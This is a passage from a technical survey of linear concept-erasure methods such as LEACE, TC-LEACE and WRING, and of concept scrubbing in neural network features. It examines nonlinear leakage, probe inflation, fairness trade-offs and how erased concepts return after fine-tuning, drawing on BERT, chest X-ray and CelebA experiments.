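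Leakage varied widely around the average, depending on the concept. After both steps, the probe's accuracy for sycophancy was 56.3%, against 56.0% for guessing, so almost no leakage remained. Leakage was still 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for safety. Closed-form erasure can evidently be enough for one concept and fail badly for another in the same models.

CovMatch does not make the covariances equal, since ΔΣ has hundreds or thousands of other eigenvalues. Avitan and colleagues regard the rest as noise, because removing three or more directions did not reduce leakage further and began to harm the second concept. The remaining differences may instead be real but spread thinly over many directions. The largest models have 5,376 features, so their ΔΣ has about 14.5 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 7,200 examples. The remaining leakage could come from these differences,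 from patterns beyond the covariance, or from both.

### Leakage or probe inflation

Some researchers see the success of nonlinear probes after linear erasure as a fault of the probes. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules from their atoms, to measure how much the networks' features encode about a molecule's geometry apart from its composition. Steier described the composition of each of 2,000 small molecules with six numbers, the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms. Steier then used linear regression to predict the features from these numbers and kept the residuals.

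As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition because it is a weighted sum of the element fractions, from the residuals. A linear probe had an R² of about zero for all six models, but boosted decision trees reached 0.68 to 0.95. Steier calls these scores inflated because the trees reconstruct the composition that the regression was supposed to remove, and recommends linear probes for such residuals. Avitan and colleagues measure erasure by what a new nonlinear probe can recover, so by their standard the same scores indicate leakage.

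It is fair to call a nonlinear probe's scores inflated when the goal is to measure information about geometry. Composition alone explains about 39% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property Steier used as the main target. A nonlinear probe could predict the gap partly by recovering the composition, and its score would overstate what the features encode about geometry. But if the goal is to hide the composition from a downstream model, the scores show that the edit failed, because that model could also use boosted trees. Steier acknowledges that nonlinear functions of composition remain in the residuals.

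The warning about inflation also applies to one of Steier's own conclusions. A neural network predicted the gap from ANI-2x's residuals with an R² of 0.784, compared with 0.331 for a linear probe. Steier attributes the difference to geometric information in nonlinear form, but some of it could be composition. Pairs of molecules with the same formula can be used to check this, because their composition is identical. On such pairs, a logistic regression on ANI-2x's residuals picked the molecule with the larger gap 87.6% of the time. Running a nonlinear probe on the same pairs would show how much more geometric information it can find than the linear one.

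The edit can also create the information that a probe finds. Steier's regression subtracts a quantity computed from each molecule's own composition, just as Oracle LEACE uses each person's own gender. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.51 among women and 0.50 among men, so it barely predicts gender. Subtracting each gender's mean leaves values of −0.51 and 0.49 for women and −0.50 and 0.50 for men. Both means are now zero, so the feature is linearly guarded, but a decision tree can identify everyone's gender from the exact value. EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can increase nonlinear information about a concept in this way, and recommends ordinary LEACE for features that will go into a deep network.

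Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed in *Confound-leakage* that this happens with real data. They used linear regression to remove the target label from the features in a bank's customer records, and the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled each feature among the customers before the regression, which destroyed any real connection with the label, the tree still reached 0.98. It reached only 0.52 on shuffled features without the regression, so the regression must have supplied the information.

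Weaker relationships can have a similar effect. When Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from speech recordings, removing a depression score from the features raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. Removing it from shuffled features still gave 0.84. Accurate prediction from shuffled features proves that the removal added information, but the test can miss added information, as it did in one of their simulations.

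LEACE and CovMatch cannot add information in this way to new data because, once fitted, they apply the same function to every feature vector, which cannot increase the information about gender. If a probe predicts gender from held-out biographies after LEACE, the encoder's features already contained that information, so "leakage" is the right word. Steier's tree scores are harder to interpret because they may combine composition that the regression missed with composition that the subtraction added. Training the same trees on features edited with LEACE would show how much composition the features contained before the edit.

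## What a classifier trained on erased features can still recover

After removing gender from the features of the biographies, someone will usually train a profession classifier on the edited features. The hope is that if the classifier's input lacks gender, its predictions will have nothing to do with gender either. Information theory seems to support this. Write Ŷ for the prediction, which depends only on the edited features r(X). The data-processing inequality states that

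I(Ŷ; Z) ≤ I(r(X); Z)

so the prediction cannot have more mutual information with gender than the features have. If the features are independent of gender, every prediction is too.

But linear erasure only brings the linear usable information to zero, and processing can increase usable information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power anyone could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. A realistic language model can predict the label only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. Similarly, in the four-point example, a linear probe gets no information from the two features, but it gets a full bit from their product. A profession classifier also processes the features, so it could make gender easier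 to predict.

### Classifiers with two answers

Suppose a classifier decides whether someone is a surgeon by checking whether a linear score on the edited features is positive. A person who sees only the decision can guess gender in four ways: always "woman", always "man", "woman" when the decision is yes, or "woman" when it is no. Each rule is a linear classifier applied to the edited features, so none can be right more often than the best linear classifier for predicting gender from those features.

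Ravfogel and colleagues proved a version of this in the paper that defined guardedness through usable information. Their theorem covers discretised logistic regressions (the paper calls logistic regressions log-linear models), which output only two probabilities, δ on one side of the boundary and 1 − δ on the other. If such a model takes the yes-or-no decision of a single linear classifier as its input, the two together form another model of the same kind. So if the edited features have less than ε of usable information about gender for this family, that classifier's decision does too.

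The discretisation matters more than it may seem. Let a be the highest accuracy of any linear classifier of gender, and m the share of the larger group. If δ is above one half, the usable information for the discretised family is

(a − m) · ln(δ/(1 − δ))

which is zero only if no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the larger group. LEACE does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with equal means, a single cutoff still classified 58.1% of people correctly. The theorem's condition fails there, and a shortlist based on a cutoff does reveal something about who is in which group.

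Ravfogel and colleagues also give a limit on how unequal the decisions can be. If half the people are women and no linear classifier of gender is right more than ½ + ε of the time, then the rates at which women and men get a "yes" differ by at most 2ε. (The paper's figure is 4ε because it adds the differences for "yes" and "no".) In the example with two normal distributions, ε is 0.081, so the limit is about 16 percentage points. The best cutoff reaches this limit, selecting 24.8% of one group and 8.7% of the other. The limit holds however unevenly women and men are spread across professions.

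### Four classes are enough to reveal the concept

Earlier papers, including one by some of the same researchers, had assumed that this protection extended to classifiers with many classes. The reasoning was that the final layer of such a classifier is linear, so it could not recover anything that linear erasure had removed. Ravfogel and colleagues found that this reasoning fails because, although the scores are linear in the features, choosing the class with the highest score is nonlinear, as is the softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities.

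Their counterexample has the same structure as the four points, with one cluster in each quadrant of the plane and Z the same in opposite quadrants. Take a classifier with four classes and the weight vectors

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1)

where α is a positive number. At the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the classifier chooses the first class. With α = 3 it gives that class a probability of 99.5%. At each of the other points it chooses the class for that quadrant. Each score on its own has the same average for both values of Z, as linear guardedness requires. But the predicted class identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines Z. A second logistic regression that receives only the predicted class can predict Z perfectly, by giving positive weights to the first and third classes and negative weights to the other two.

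The general theorem applies whenever a set of flat boundaries through the origin divides the feature space into regions and Z is constant within each region. The construction gives each region its own class. That class's weight vector is the sum of the vectors perpendicular to the boundaries, with a vector's sign reversed if the region lies on the negative side of its boundary. For a point inside the region, every term of the class's score is positive. The weight vector of any other class differs in at least one sign, so its score is lower. Multiplying all the weights by a large enough α makes the classifier assign the correct class a probability close to 1. The predicted class then carries nearly all the information about Z, which is almost one bit in the balanced case.

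The theorem shows that some classifier reveals the concept, but not that training on professions would produce one, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the biographies. They reduced BERT's features to 256 dimensions and removed gender with R-LACE, the adversarial linear eraser. Logistic regressions trained to predict gender from the result beat the majority guess by no more than 2%. The researchers then drew fifteen random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and trained a classifier to tell each pair apart. They measured how well a second logistic regression could predict gender from the first one's decisions on held-out biographies. These decisions revealed much less about gender than the original features. When the two models were instead trained together to predict gender, the first one's output revealed more, because R-LACE's protection did not fully generalize to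 new data.

For the case with more classes, they trained only the second kind of model, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes in the middle. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These classes had nothing to do with professions, because the model was trained to reveal gender as well as possible. In effect, it was a small neural network with a softmax hidden layer. The result confirms that a nonlinear model can recover gender after linear erasure, but it does not measure what an ordinary profession classifier would reveal.

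The predictions of an ordinary, accurate profession classifier would reveal something about gender even if its features contained no other trace of it. Few surgeons in the biographies are women, so anyone who learns that a person is a surgeon can guess "man" and usually be right. This is separate from whether the classifier treats female and male surgeons differently.

### The profession classifier before and after refitting

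*LEACE* measured this difference in treatment in its profession experiment. For each profession, it calculated the gap in true-positive rates, which is the share of women in that profession whom the classifier correctly identified minus the same share for men. For example, the gap for surgeons was −16.5 points in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study. *LEACE* then squared the gaps, averaged them over all professions and took the square root.

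| Features | Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained on original features | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | Not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE | Refitted on edited features | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The middle row appears to come from the classifier trained before the edit, since the paper later describes "re-fitting" it. Without refitting, the edit cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting recovered less than half of the lost accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

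The old classifier's weights were fitted to the original features, and part of its score came from the component that LEACE removes, so the edit eliminated or reduced that part. Refitting chooses new weights, which can use any remaining direction that helps predict profession, including directions along which women and men in the same profession still differ. These differences can remain because LEACE equalises only the mean features of all women and all men.

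A different linear eraser would probably not have helped, because an unpenalised logistic regression refitted after SPLINCE or Mean Projection makes the same predictions as one refitted after LEACE. Keeping the smaller gap would require leaving the old classifier in place, and the theorem behind LEACE does not guarantee a small gap even then.

### Overall and within-class erasure conflict

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the task label and the concept are associated, features cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class unless they lose all linear information about the task.

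Let Y = 1 for surgeons and 0 for everyone else, and let q be the share of surgeons. Write c₁ for the covariance between the features and gender among surgeons, μ₁ for the surgeons' mean feature vector and ρ₁ for the share of women among them. Let c₀, μ₀ and ρ₀ be the same quantities for everyone else. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The first two terms come from differences between women and men in the same class. The third arises because surgeons have different features from other people and are less often women. The third term would remain even if female and male surgeons had identical features.

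This equation also holds for edited features. Overall guardedness makes the left side zero, and guardedness within each class makes c₀ and c₁ zero. The third term must then be zero too, so either ρ₁ = ρ₀, which means profession and gender are unrelated, or μ₁ = μ₀, which means no linear classifier can use the features to predict profession.

Suppose 10% of women and 30% of men are surgeons, and that within each gender a linear score averages one point higher for surgeons than for others. If women and men in the same profession had the same average score, the overall average would be 0.2 points lower for women. Overall guardedness rules out this difference, so the score must average 0.2 points higher for women than for men of the same profession. The gap between surgeons and others could instead differ by gender, but no linear score whose average still differs between surgeons and others can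 have equal averages for women and men within each profession.

Removing the nonlinear information as well does not resolve the conflict. Suppose the edited features are fully independent of gender, and consider any score computed from them, linear or not. Let h₁ be the probability that the score exceeds some cutoff among surgeons, and h₀ the same probability among others. If the score is independent of gender within each class, the probability is

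h₀ + 0.1(h₁ − h₀) among women and h₀ + 0.3(h₁ − h₀) among men

Full independence requires these to be equal, so h₁ = h₀. This holds for every cutoff, so the score cannot help predict profession. Researchers in fair classification call this result the incompatibility of independence and separation. Even a perfect eraser of gender must therefore either destroy the information about profession or leave women and men distinguishable within at least one profession.

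When the task label and the concept are unrelated, the two goals no longer conflict, but achieving one still does not ensure the other. He et al. give an example in which the label Y and the concept Z are independent fair coin flips, and the only feature is Y XOR Z, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. The feature alone is useless for predicting Z, but anyone who also knows Y can work out Z exactly.

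### A task-conditional eraser

The right goal depends on what the features are for. He et al. consider a hospital that shares features of its X-rays so that others can train a model for one diagnosis. Recipients are meant to learn the diagnosis and may guess other attributes from it. He et al. call such guesses "imputation" and want the eraser to remove only "conditional leakage", which is what the features reveal about the concept among patients with the same diagnosis.

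Their method, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the third term of the equation alone:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Π_C Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the overall mean and covariance matrix, as in LEACE, and Π_C is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁. TC-LEACE is ordinary LEACE applied to two target variables. One equals Z − ρ₁ for surgeons and zero for non-surgeons, and the other equals Z − ρ₀ for non-surgeons and zero for surgeons. TC-LEACE therefore makes the smallest edit that linearly guards the concept within both classes. Fitting it requires task and concept labels, but applying it to new features does not.

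After the edit, the remaining covariance with the concept is

Cov(r(X), Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) · Cov(r(X), Y)

A linear probe for gender that ignores profession can therefore beat chance again, because predicting profession helps predict gender. TC-LEACE also removes up to two directions where LEACE removes one, because it must guard the concept within both classes, even if the task and the concept are unrelated. In that case the third term is zero, so keeping it does not offset any accuracy lost by removing the extra direction.

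### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. The difference between these shares, β, is 0.77. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886.

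The table gives AUROCs for features from RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. The attacker in the third and fourth rows is either a logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data. When the AUROC is measured within a diagnosis, the attacker also receives the diagnosis as an input.

| What is predicted | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
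| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from features alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the edited features still held information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could distinguish those with a tube from those without, with an AUROC of 0.771. A linear probe for the tube did not detect this information and scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as LEACE guarantees. The attacker's overall score of 0.804 from the features alone doesn't show it either, because the diagnosis alone gives a higher score.

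LEACE also greatly reduced the linear classifier's ability to detect pneumothorax. Most of the loss (73%) came from comparisons between patients who differ in both diagnosis and tube status. The classifier's AUROC for separating treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 on the original features to 0.614 after LEACE, while its AUROC for untreated pneumothoraces fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Guardedness requires a shift in the scores, and this shift moved treated patients' scores towards those of healthy patients.

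He and colleagues derived a formula for this loss. Suppose scores are normally distributed with equal variance in all four groups, and the classifier has the same AUROC, A, among patients with a tube as among those without. For treated patients against healthy ones without a tube, guardedness then reduces the AUROC to

Φ((1 − β) · Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = 0.90 and β = 0.77 this is 0.62. A hospital can therefore estimate the cost before it edits anything. The version that uses only the original features put this part of the loss at 0.146. The actual loss was 0.128, smaller because guardedness held only approximately for new patients.

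TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's total loss and left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE. It also outperformed LEACE on images without any tube, so the improvement did not come only from letting the classifier use the tube as a shortcut. The neural network had lost little under LEACE because it could still recover most of the information about pneumothorax, just as the attacker's network could still detect the tube.

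The logistic regression's scores within a diagnosis need careful interpretation, since TC-LEACE should have brought them to 0.5. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. He and colleagues therefore refitted both erasers on the features they were going to release. With TC-LEACE, the logistic regression then scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups, which is chance. With LEACE, it scored 0.564 and 0.530, as expected from the conflict between the two goals. This linear leakage is small compared with what the neural network recovered from the same features, scoring 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. Most of the conditional leakage in this case is nonlinear, and choosing the right linear target does little to reduce it.

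A third method, orthogonalisation, made tube status easier to recover, raising the neural network's AUROC within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. Other researchers had proposed this method for medical images. It subtracts the part of the features that a regression predicts from each patient's own tube status. Because the overall difference between patients with and without a tube is mostly a difference in diagnosis, subtracting it separates patients with the same diagnosis by tube status. Oracle LEACE can similarly add information about a concept by using each person's label.

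### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The hospital data contain only one task and one concept. To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images to analyse. The association ranged from zero to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones. They computed features with four general-purpose encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a masked autoencoder.

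After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label had an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 within task classes, depending on the encoder. Measured as the AUROC's distance from 0.5, 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. Attackers without the task label did about equally well, so most of the remaining leakage is ordinary nonlinear leakage. The conflict is clearer with a logistic regression that knows the task label, which on CLIP features scored an average of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

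In that third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss from comparing people who differed in both attributes. In the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the researchers had predicted it would be. TC-LEACE is therefore worth the extra labels mainly when the task and the concept are strongly associated, as in the hospital.

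This study did not test the biographies. The gap in true-positive rates is measured within each profession, so a task-conditional eraser seems better suited than LEACE to reducing it, but with twenty-eight professions it would have to estimate up to twenty-eight directions, some from few examples. The task-conditional eraser would also keep the association between gender and profession in the scores, which some users of a recruiting tool will not want.

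*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* keeps the goal of overall erasure and tries to make it less costly. Its method first transforms the features so that the concept and the task depend less on the same directions, and an existing eraser then removes the concept. To measure the overlap, the method applies LEACE to the concept and computes

1 − (linear information about the task after erasure) / (linear information about the task before)

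where "linear information" means usable information for a linear probe. A value of 0.4 would mean that erasing the concept costs 40% of what a linear probe can use for the task. Across the datasets and erasers tested, the extra step raised accuracy in the worst-off group by 21.89 points on average, at similar leakage. This can make overall erasure much less damaging, but it cannot avoid the conflict that He and colleagues identified. If the task and the concept are associated and the result is linearly guarded overall, any linear task signal that survives still comes with conditional leakage.

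### Removing one concept can strengthen another

Erasure can also affect concepts that nobody was trying to change. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models such as CLIP, which place images and phrases in the same feature space. To find pictures for the phrase "a photo of a dog", a user ranks images by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The paper defines the bias of a phrase as its similarity to one group, such as indoor scenes, minus its similarity to another, such as outdoor scenes.

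Projection removes the component of the phrase's vector v that lies along the unwanted concept. Write Pv for that component. Removing it shortens the vector, and the length is in the denominator of every cosine similarity. For any concept whose directions are perpendicular to the removed ones,

new bias = old bias · ‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖

Suppose v has length 1 and the component for background has length 0.6. The remaining vector has length 0.8, so a bias towards one breed of dog over another is multiplied by 1/0.8, an increase of 25%. If the two concepts overlap, a second term may increase the bias further or reduce it. Gerych and colleagues found that the directions for gender and race in their datasets were nearly perpendicular, so amplification should be common there.

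Their remedy, WRING, rotates the vector instead of shortening it:

v − Pv + ‖Pv‖ · w

The vector w has length 1, lies in the space of the unwanted concept, and is equally similar to all of the concept's groups. If the directions for "indoors" and "outdoors" are perpendicular, w points halfway between them. The phrase is then equally close to both, and its length and its similarities to anything perpendicular to the concept are unchanged.

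The amplification formula holds only for cosine similarity. A linear classifier uses dot products without dividing by length, so its score along a perpendicular direction does not change. Even in image search, the factor multiplies a phrase's similarity to every image by the same amount, so it cannot change the images' order. The order changes because background no longer influences it, so breed has a larger share of the remaining influence.

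Gerych and colleagues measured the mix of groups among the top-ranked images for three CLIP models and datasets of people, dogs and clothing. Projection generally changed the balance of the untargeted concept much more than WRING did. Results were more mixed in a separate test that predicted hair colour on CelebA after debiasing for gender. Accuracy for the worse-off gender rose from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and 80.6% with WRING, but accuracy gaps for attributes that neither method targeted mostly widened. The gap by age grew from 1.6 points to 5.1 with projection and 4.1 with WRING, and the gap by skin tone grew from 5.3 points to 6.4 with projection and 8.9 with WRING.

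WRING also does not provide linear guardedness. It keeps the length of the removed component as a coordinate along w. If that length is greater on average for images of women than for images of men, the class means differ and a linear probe can still predict gender.

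## Erasing a concept inside a deep network

Erasure can also edit the features at an intermediate layer, in which case the downstream model is the rest of the network. Its nonlinear layers can convert information that a linear probe cannot use into a form that a linear probe can use.

The earlier feature, which LEACE leaves unchanged, has mean 0 in both classes but variance 1 in the narrow class and 4 in the wide one. A ReLU unit in the next layer would output max(0, x). For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π), or 0.40 in the narrow class and 0.80 in the wide one. The class means now differ, and the unit's output has an AUROC of 0.55. Adding the output of a second unit, max(0, −x), gives |x|, which has an AUROC of 0.70. A product unit that computes x² does equally well, with class averages of 1 and 4.

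ReLU units can expose any other kind of dependence between the features and the concept. If s is a weighted sum of the features, the average of max(0, s − t) falls as the threshold t rises, at a rate equal to the share of examples with s above t. Two classes with the same average at every threshold therefore have the same distribution of s. If this holds for every weighted sum, the Cramér–Wold theorem implies that the classes have the same distribution of features. So unless the features are fully independent of the concept, some ReLU unit makes part of the concept linearly readable.

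A trained network has a limited set of units, so it may not contain the ones needed to recover an erased concept. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on twelve-layer BERT. They used INLP to remove part of speech from one layer, ran the later layers with their weights unchanged, and trained new linear probes on those layers. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the new probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from a higher layer, the probes were 16.6 to 46.4 points less accurate.

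The early layers' features probably still identified the word, so later layers could recover its part of speech. When the researchers masked each word, much less of the part-of-speech information removed at the second layer reappeared in later ones. Probes on those later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag.

A concept can also return from positions that an edit did not touch. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this in image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird. They ran each classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer, they replaced the first run's features at the cue's location with those from the second run, and computed

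(original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score without the cue)

where each score is for the class that the classifier originally predicted. If the score is 8 with the cue, 5 without it and 5.6 after the swap, the swap has removed 80% of the cue's effect. Swaps at early layers removed much of the effect. In later layers the cue's information spread to other locations, and eventually a swap at the original location made little difference. The swap replaces linear and nonlinear information alike, so even a perfect local eraser would act too late at that stage. An eraser that edits every position avoids this problem.

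### Amnesic probing

A concept that reappears in later layers may still have no effect on what the network does. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues measured this effect directly by removing a property from BERT's features and checking how well BERT still predicted the words in a text. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions to show how much damage any edit of that size would do. As another, they added the correct labels back to the features and retrained the later part of the network. If the labels restore the lost accuracy, the missing property can account for the damage.

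BERT predicted 94% of words correctly when they were included in its input. A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing this information from the last layer did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered that accuracy to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

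INLP removes so many directions that these results are hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent. Accuracy was 94.1% without any edit.

| Property removed | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
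|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For the first two properties, INLP applied more than 760 projections to 768-dimensional features, and the same number of random projections did even more damage. Those INLP results are therefore no evidence that BERT uses either property. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and always did more damage than its random control, which is evidence that BERT uses the properties, but the effects were much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 7 percentage points with LEACE and 85 with INLP.

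The size of the effect still depends on the eraser. Mean Projection targets the same differences between class means as LEACE, but it lowered accuracy to 79.5% for grammatical relations, about twice the loss LEACE caused. The choice of eraser matters here because the researchers did not retrain BERT's later layers.

The layer where a concept seems to matter most also depends on the erasure method. In the part-of-speech experiment from *LEACE*, where INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17, the researchers edited one BERT layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues, using INLP, also found the largest effect at layer 11 when BERT could see the words. They subtracted the damage caused by removing an equal number of random directions, which suggests that the peak at layer 6 was mostly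 general damage. When the words were masked, they found that part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, so the location also depends on the task.

### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept from one layer leaves later layers free to rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because its damage accumulates until a language model produces gibberish. The procedure is:

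1. Run the training text through the network as far as the first layer to be edited, and collect the features.
2. Fit LEACE to these features and the concept labels.
3. Apply the edit to the features.
4. Feed the edited features through the next layer, and repeat from step 2 with the result.

Each edit has to be fitted after the previous one has been applied, because editing a layer changes the features that later layers compute. Suppose women and men have means of 0.5 and −0.5 on x₁, and x₂ is an independent feature with mean 0 in both groups but variance 4 among women and 1 among men. The next layer outputs x₁ and max(0, x₂). In the original network, the groups' mean outputs differ by (1, 0.40), so an edit fitted to those outputs removes that direction. But the first layer's edit replaces x₁ with a constant, which changes the difference to (0, 0.40). The second edit would leave part of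 this new difference in place unless it was fitted after the first edit.

Even a correctly scrubbed network can use the concept within a layer. The layer may receive linearly guarded features, recover the concept in its hidden units, and use it to compute its output before the next edit.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens, labeled by an automatic tagger, and tested the models on another 4 million. The table shows the loss in bits per byte, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Random erasure removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only how often each token occurs.

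| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | Spectral removal | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions from LLaMA 7B had no visible effect, while erasing the directions LEACE removes raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte. The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

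It is less certain how much of the increase comes from losing part of speech. Spectral removal erases the same linear information, but it raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, so at least 1.5 of those bits come from collateral damage to other information or to the network's computations. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted worse than token frequencies alone would. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use those frequencies, so LEACE must cause collateral damage too.

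LEACE makes the smallest change to the features, but that change may still be harmful. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, showed this with small networks that compress sixteen quantities into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They made two of the quantities, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis. Applying LEACE to B lowered the AUROC for detecting it from 0.853 to 0.502, which is chance, but more than doubled the mean squared error for A, from 0.020 to 0.044.

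If the directions of A and B have cosine ρ, a linear edit that removes B and keeps A intact must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

This is 2.3 for ρ = −0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = −0.99. At ρ = −1 no such edit exists. When the networks learned their own directions, nearly opposite pairs formed in 5% of runs if A and B occurred independently, and in 48% under the setting that most strongly discouraged them from occurring together. Parts of speech rarely occur together, since a word in a sentence is normally only one of them, such as a noun or a conjunction. Random erasure is a weak control for this kind of damage because a random direction is unlikely to coincide with one that the network uses for something else.

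### What further training does

So far, the network's weights have stayed fixed. Fine-tuning changes them and can restore a bias in two ways. The encoder can change so that the group means differ again, or later layers can learn to use nonlinear information that the edit left behind. Refitting a linear eraser corrects only the first problem.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) debiased seven masked language models (BERT and similar models) in three ways and then fine-tuned them on tasks such as predicting professions from biographies. One method trained the hidden layers to remove gender by orthogonal projection. Another swapped gendered words in the training text, and the third randomly switched off more of the network during training. With all three, the models relearned social biases from associations in the new texts and from biased labels. Bias scores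 for the language models themselves correlated only weakly with bias in the final tasks.

*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) adds that the amount of bias a model relearns depends on how biased the new data are. The debiased model's bias was approximately a lower bound on its bias after fine-tuning. The paper attributes the relearning to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

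These findings are a reason not to debias a model once and then fine-tune it freely. They are weaker evidence that the models exploited nonlinear traces of gender, because a model that takes the original text as input still receives words like "she" and can learn a new gender direction from them. Projection can also help despite fine-tuning. In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) found that simple projections applied to BERT's internal features could reduce bias both in BERT and in a fine-tuned task, though reducing it in one did not necessarily reduce it in the other.

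One remedy is to erase the concept after fine-tuning. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing with Sufficient Projection*, edit the features that the final task uses, so the edit fits the trained features. Fine-tuning also usually changes the last layers most. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured changes at seven depths and found that they increased towards the output in 189 of 190 standard training runs. An edit fitted to late features before fine-tuning is therefore especially likely not to fit them afterwards.

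Training does not always bring a suppressed concept back. Samanta and colleagues trained their small networks to stop outputting B. A linear probe still detected B in the hidden features with an AUROC of 0.867 when they froze the encoder, but the AUROC fell to 0.511 when they trained the encoder at the same rate as the rest of the network. Training only the other fifteen outputs could also weaken B's contribution, because B interfered with them. More flexible predictors still detected traces of B.

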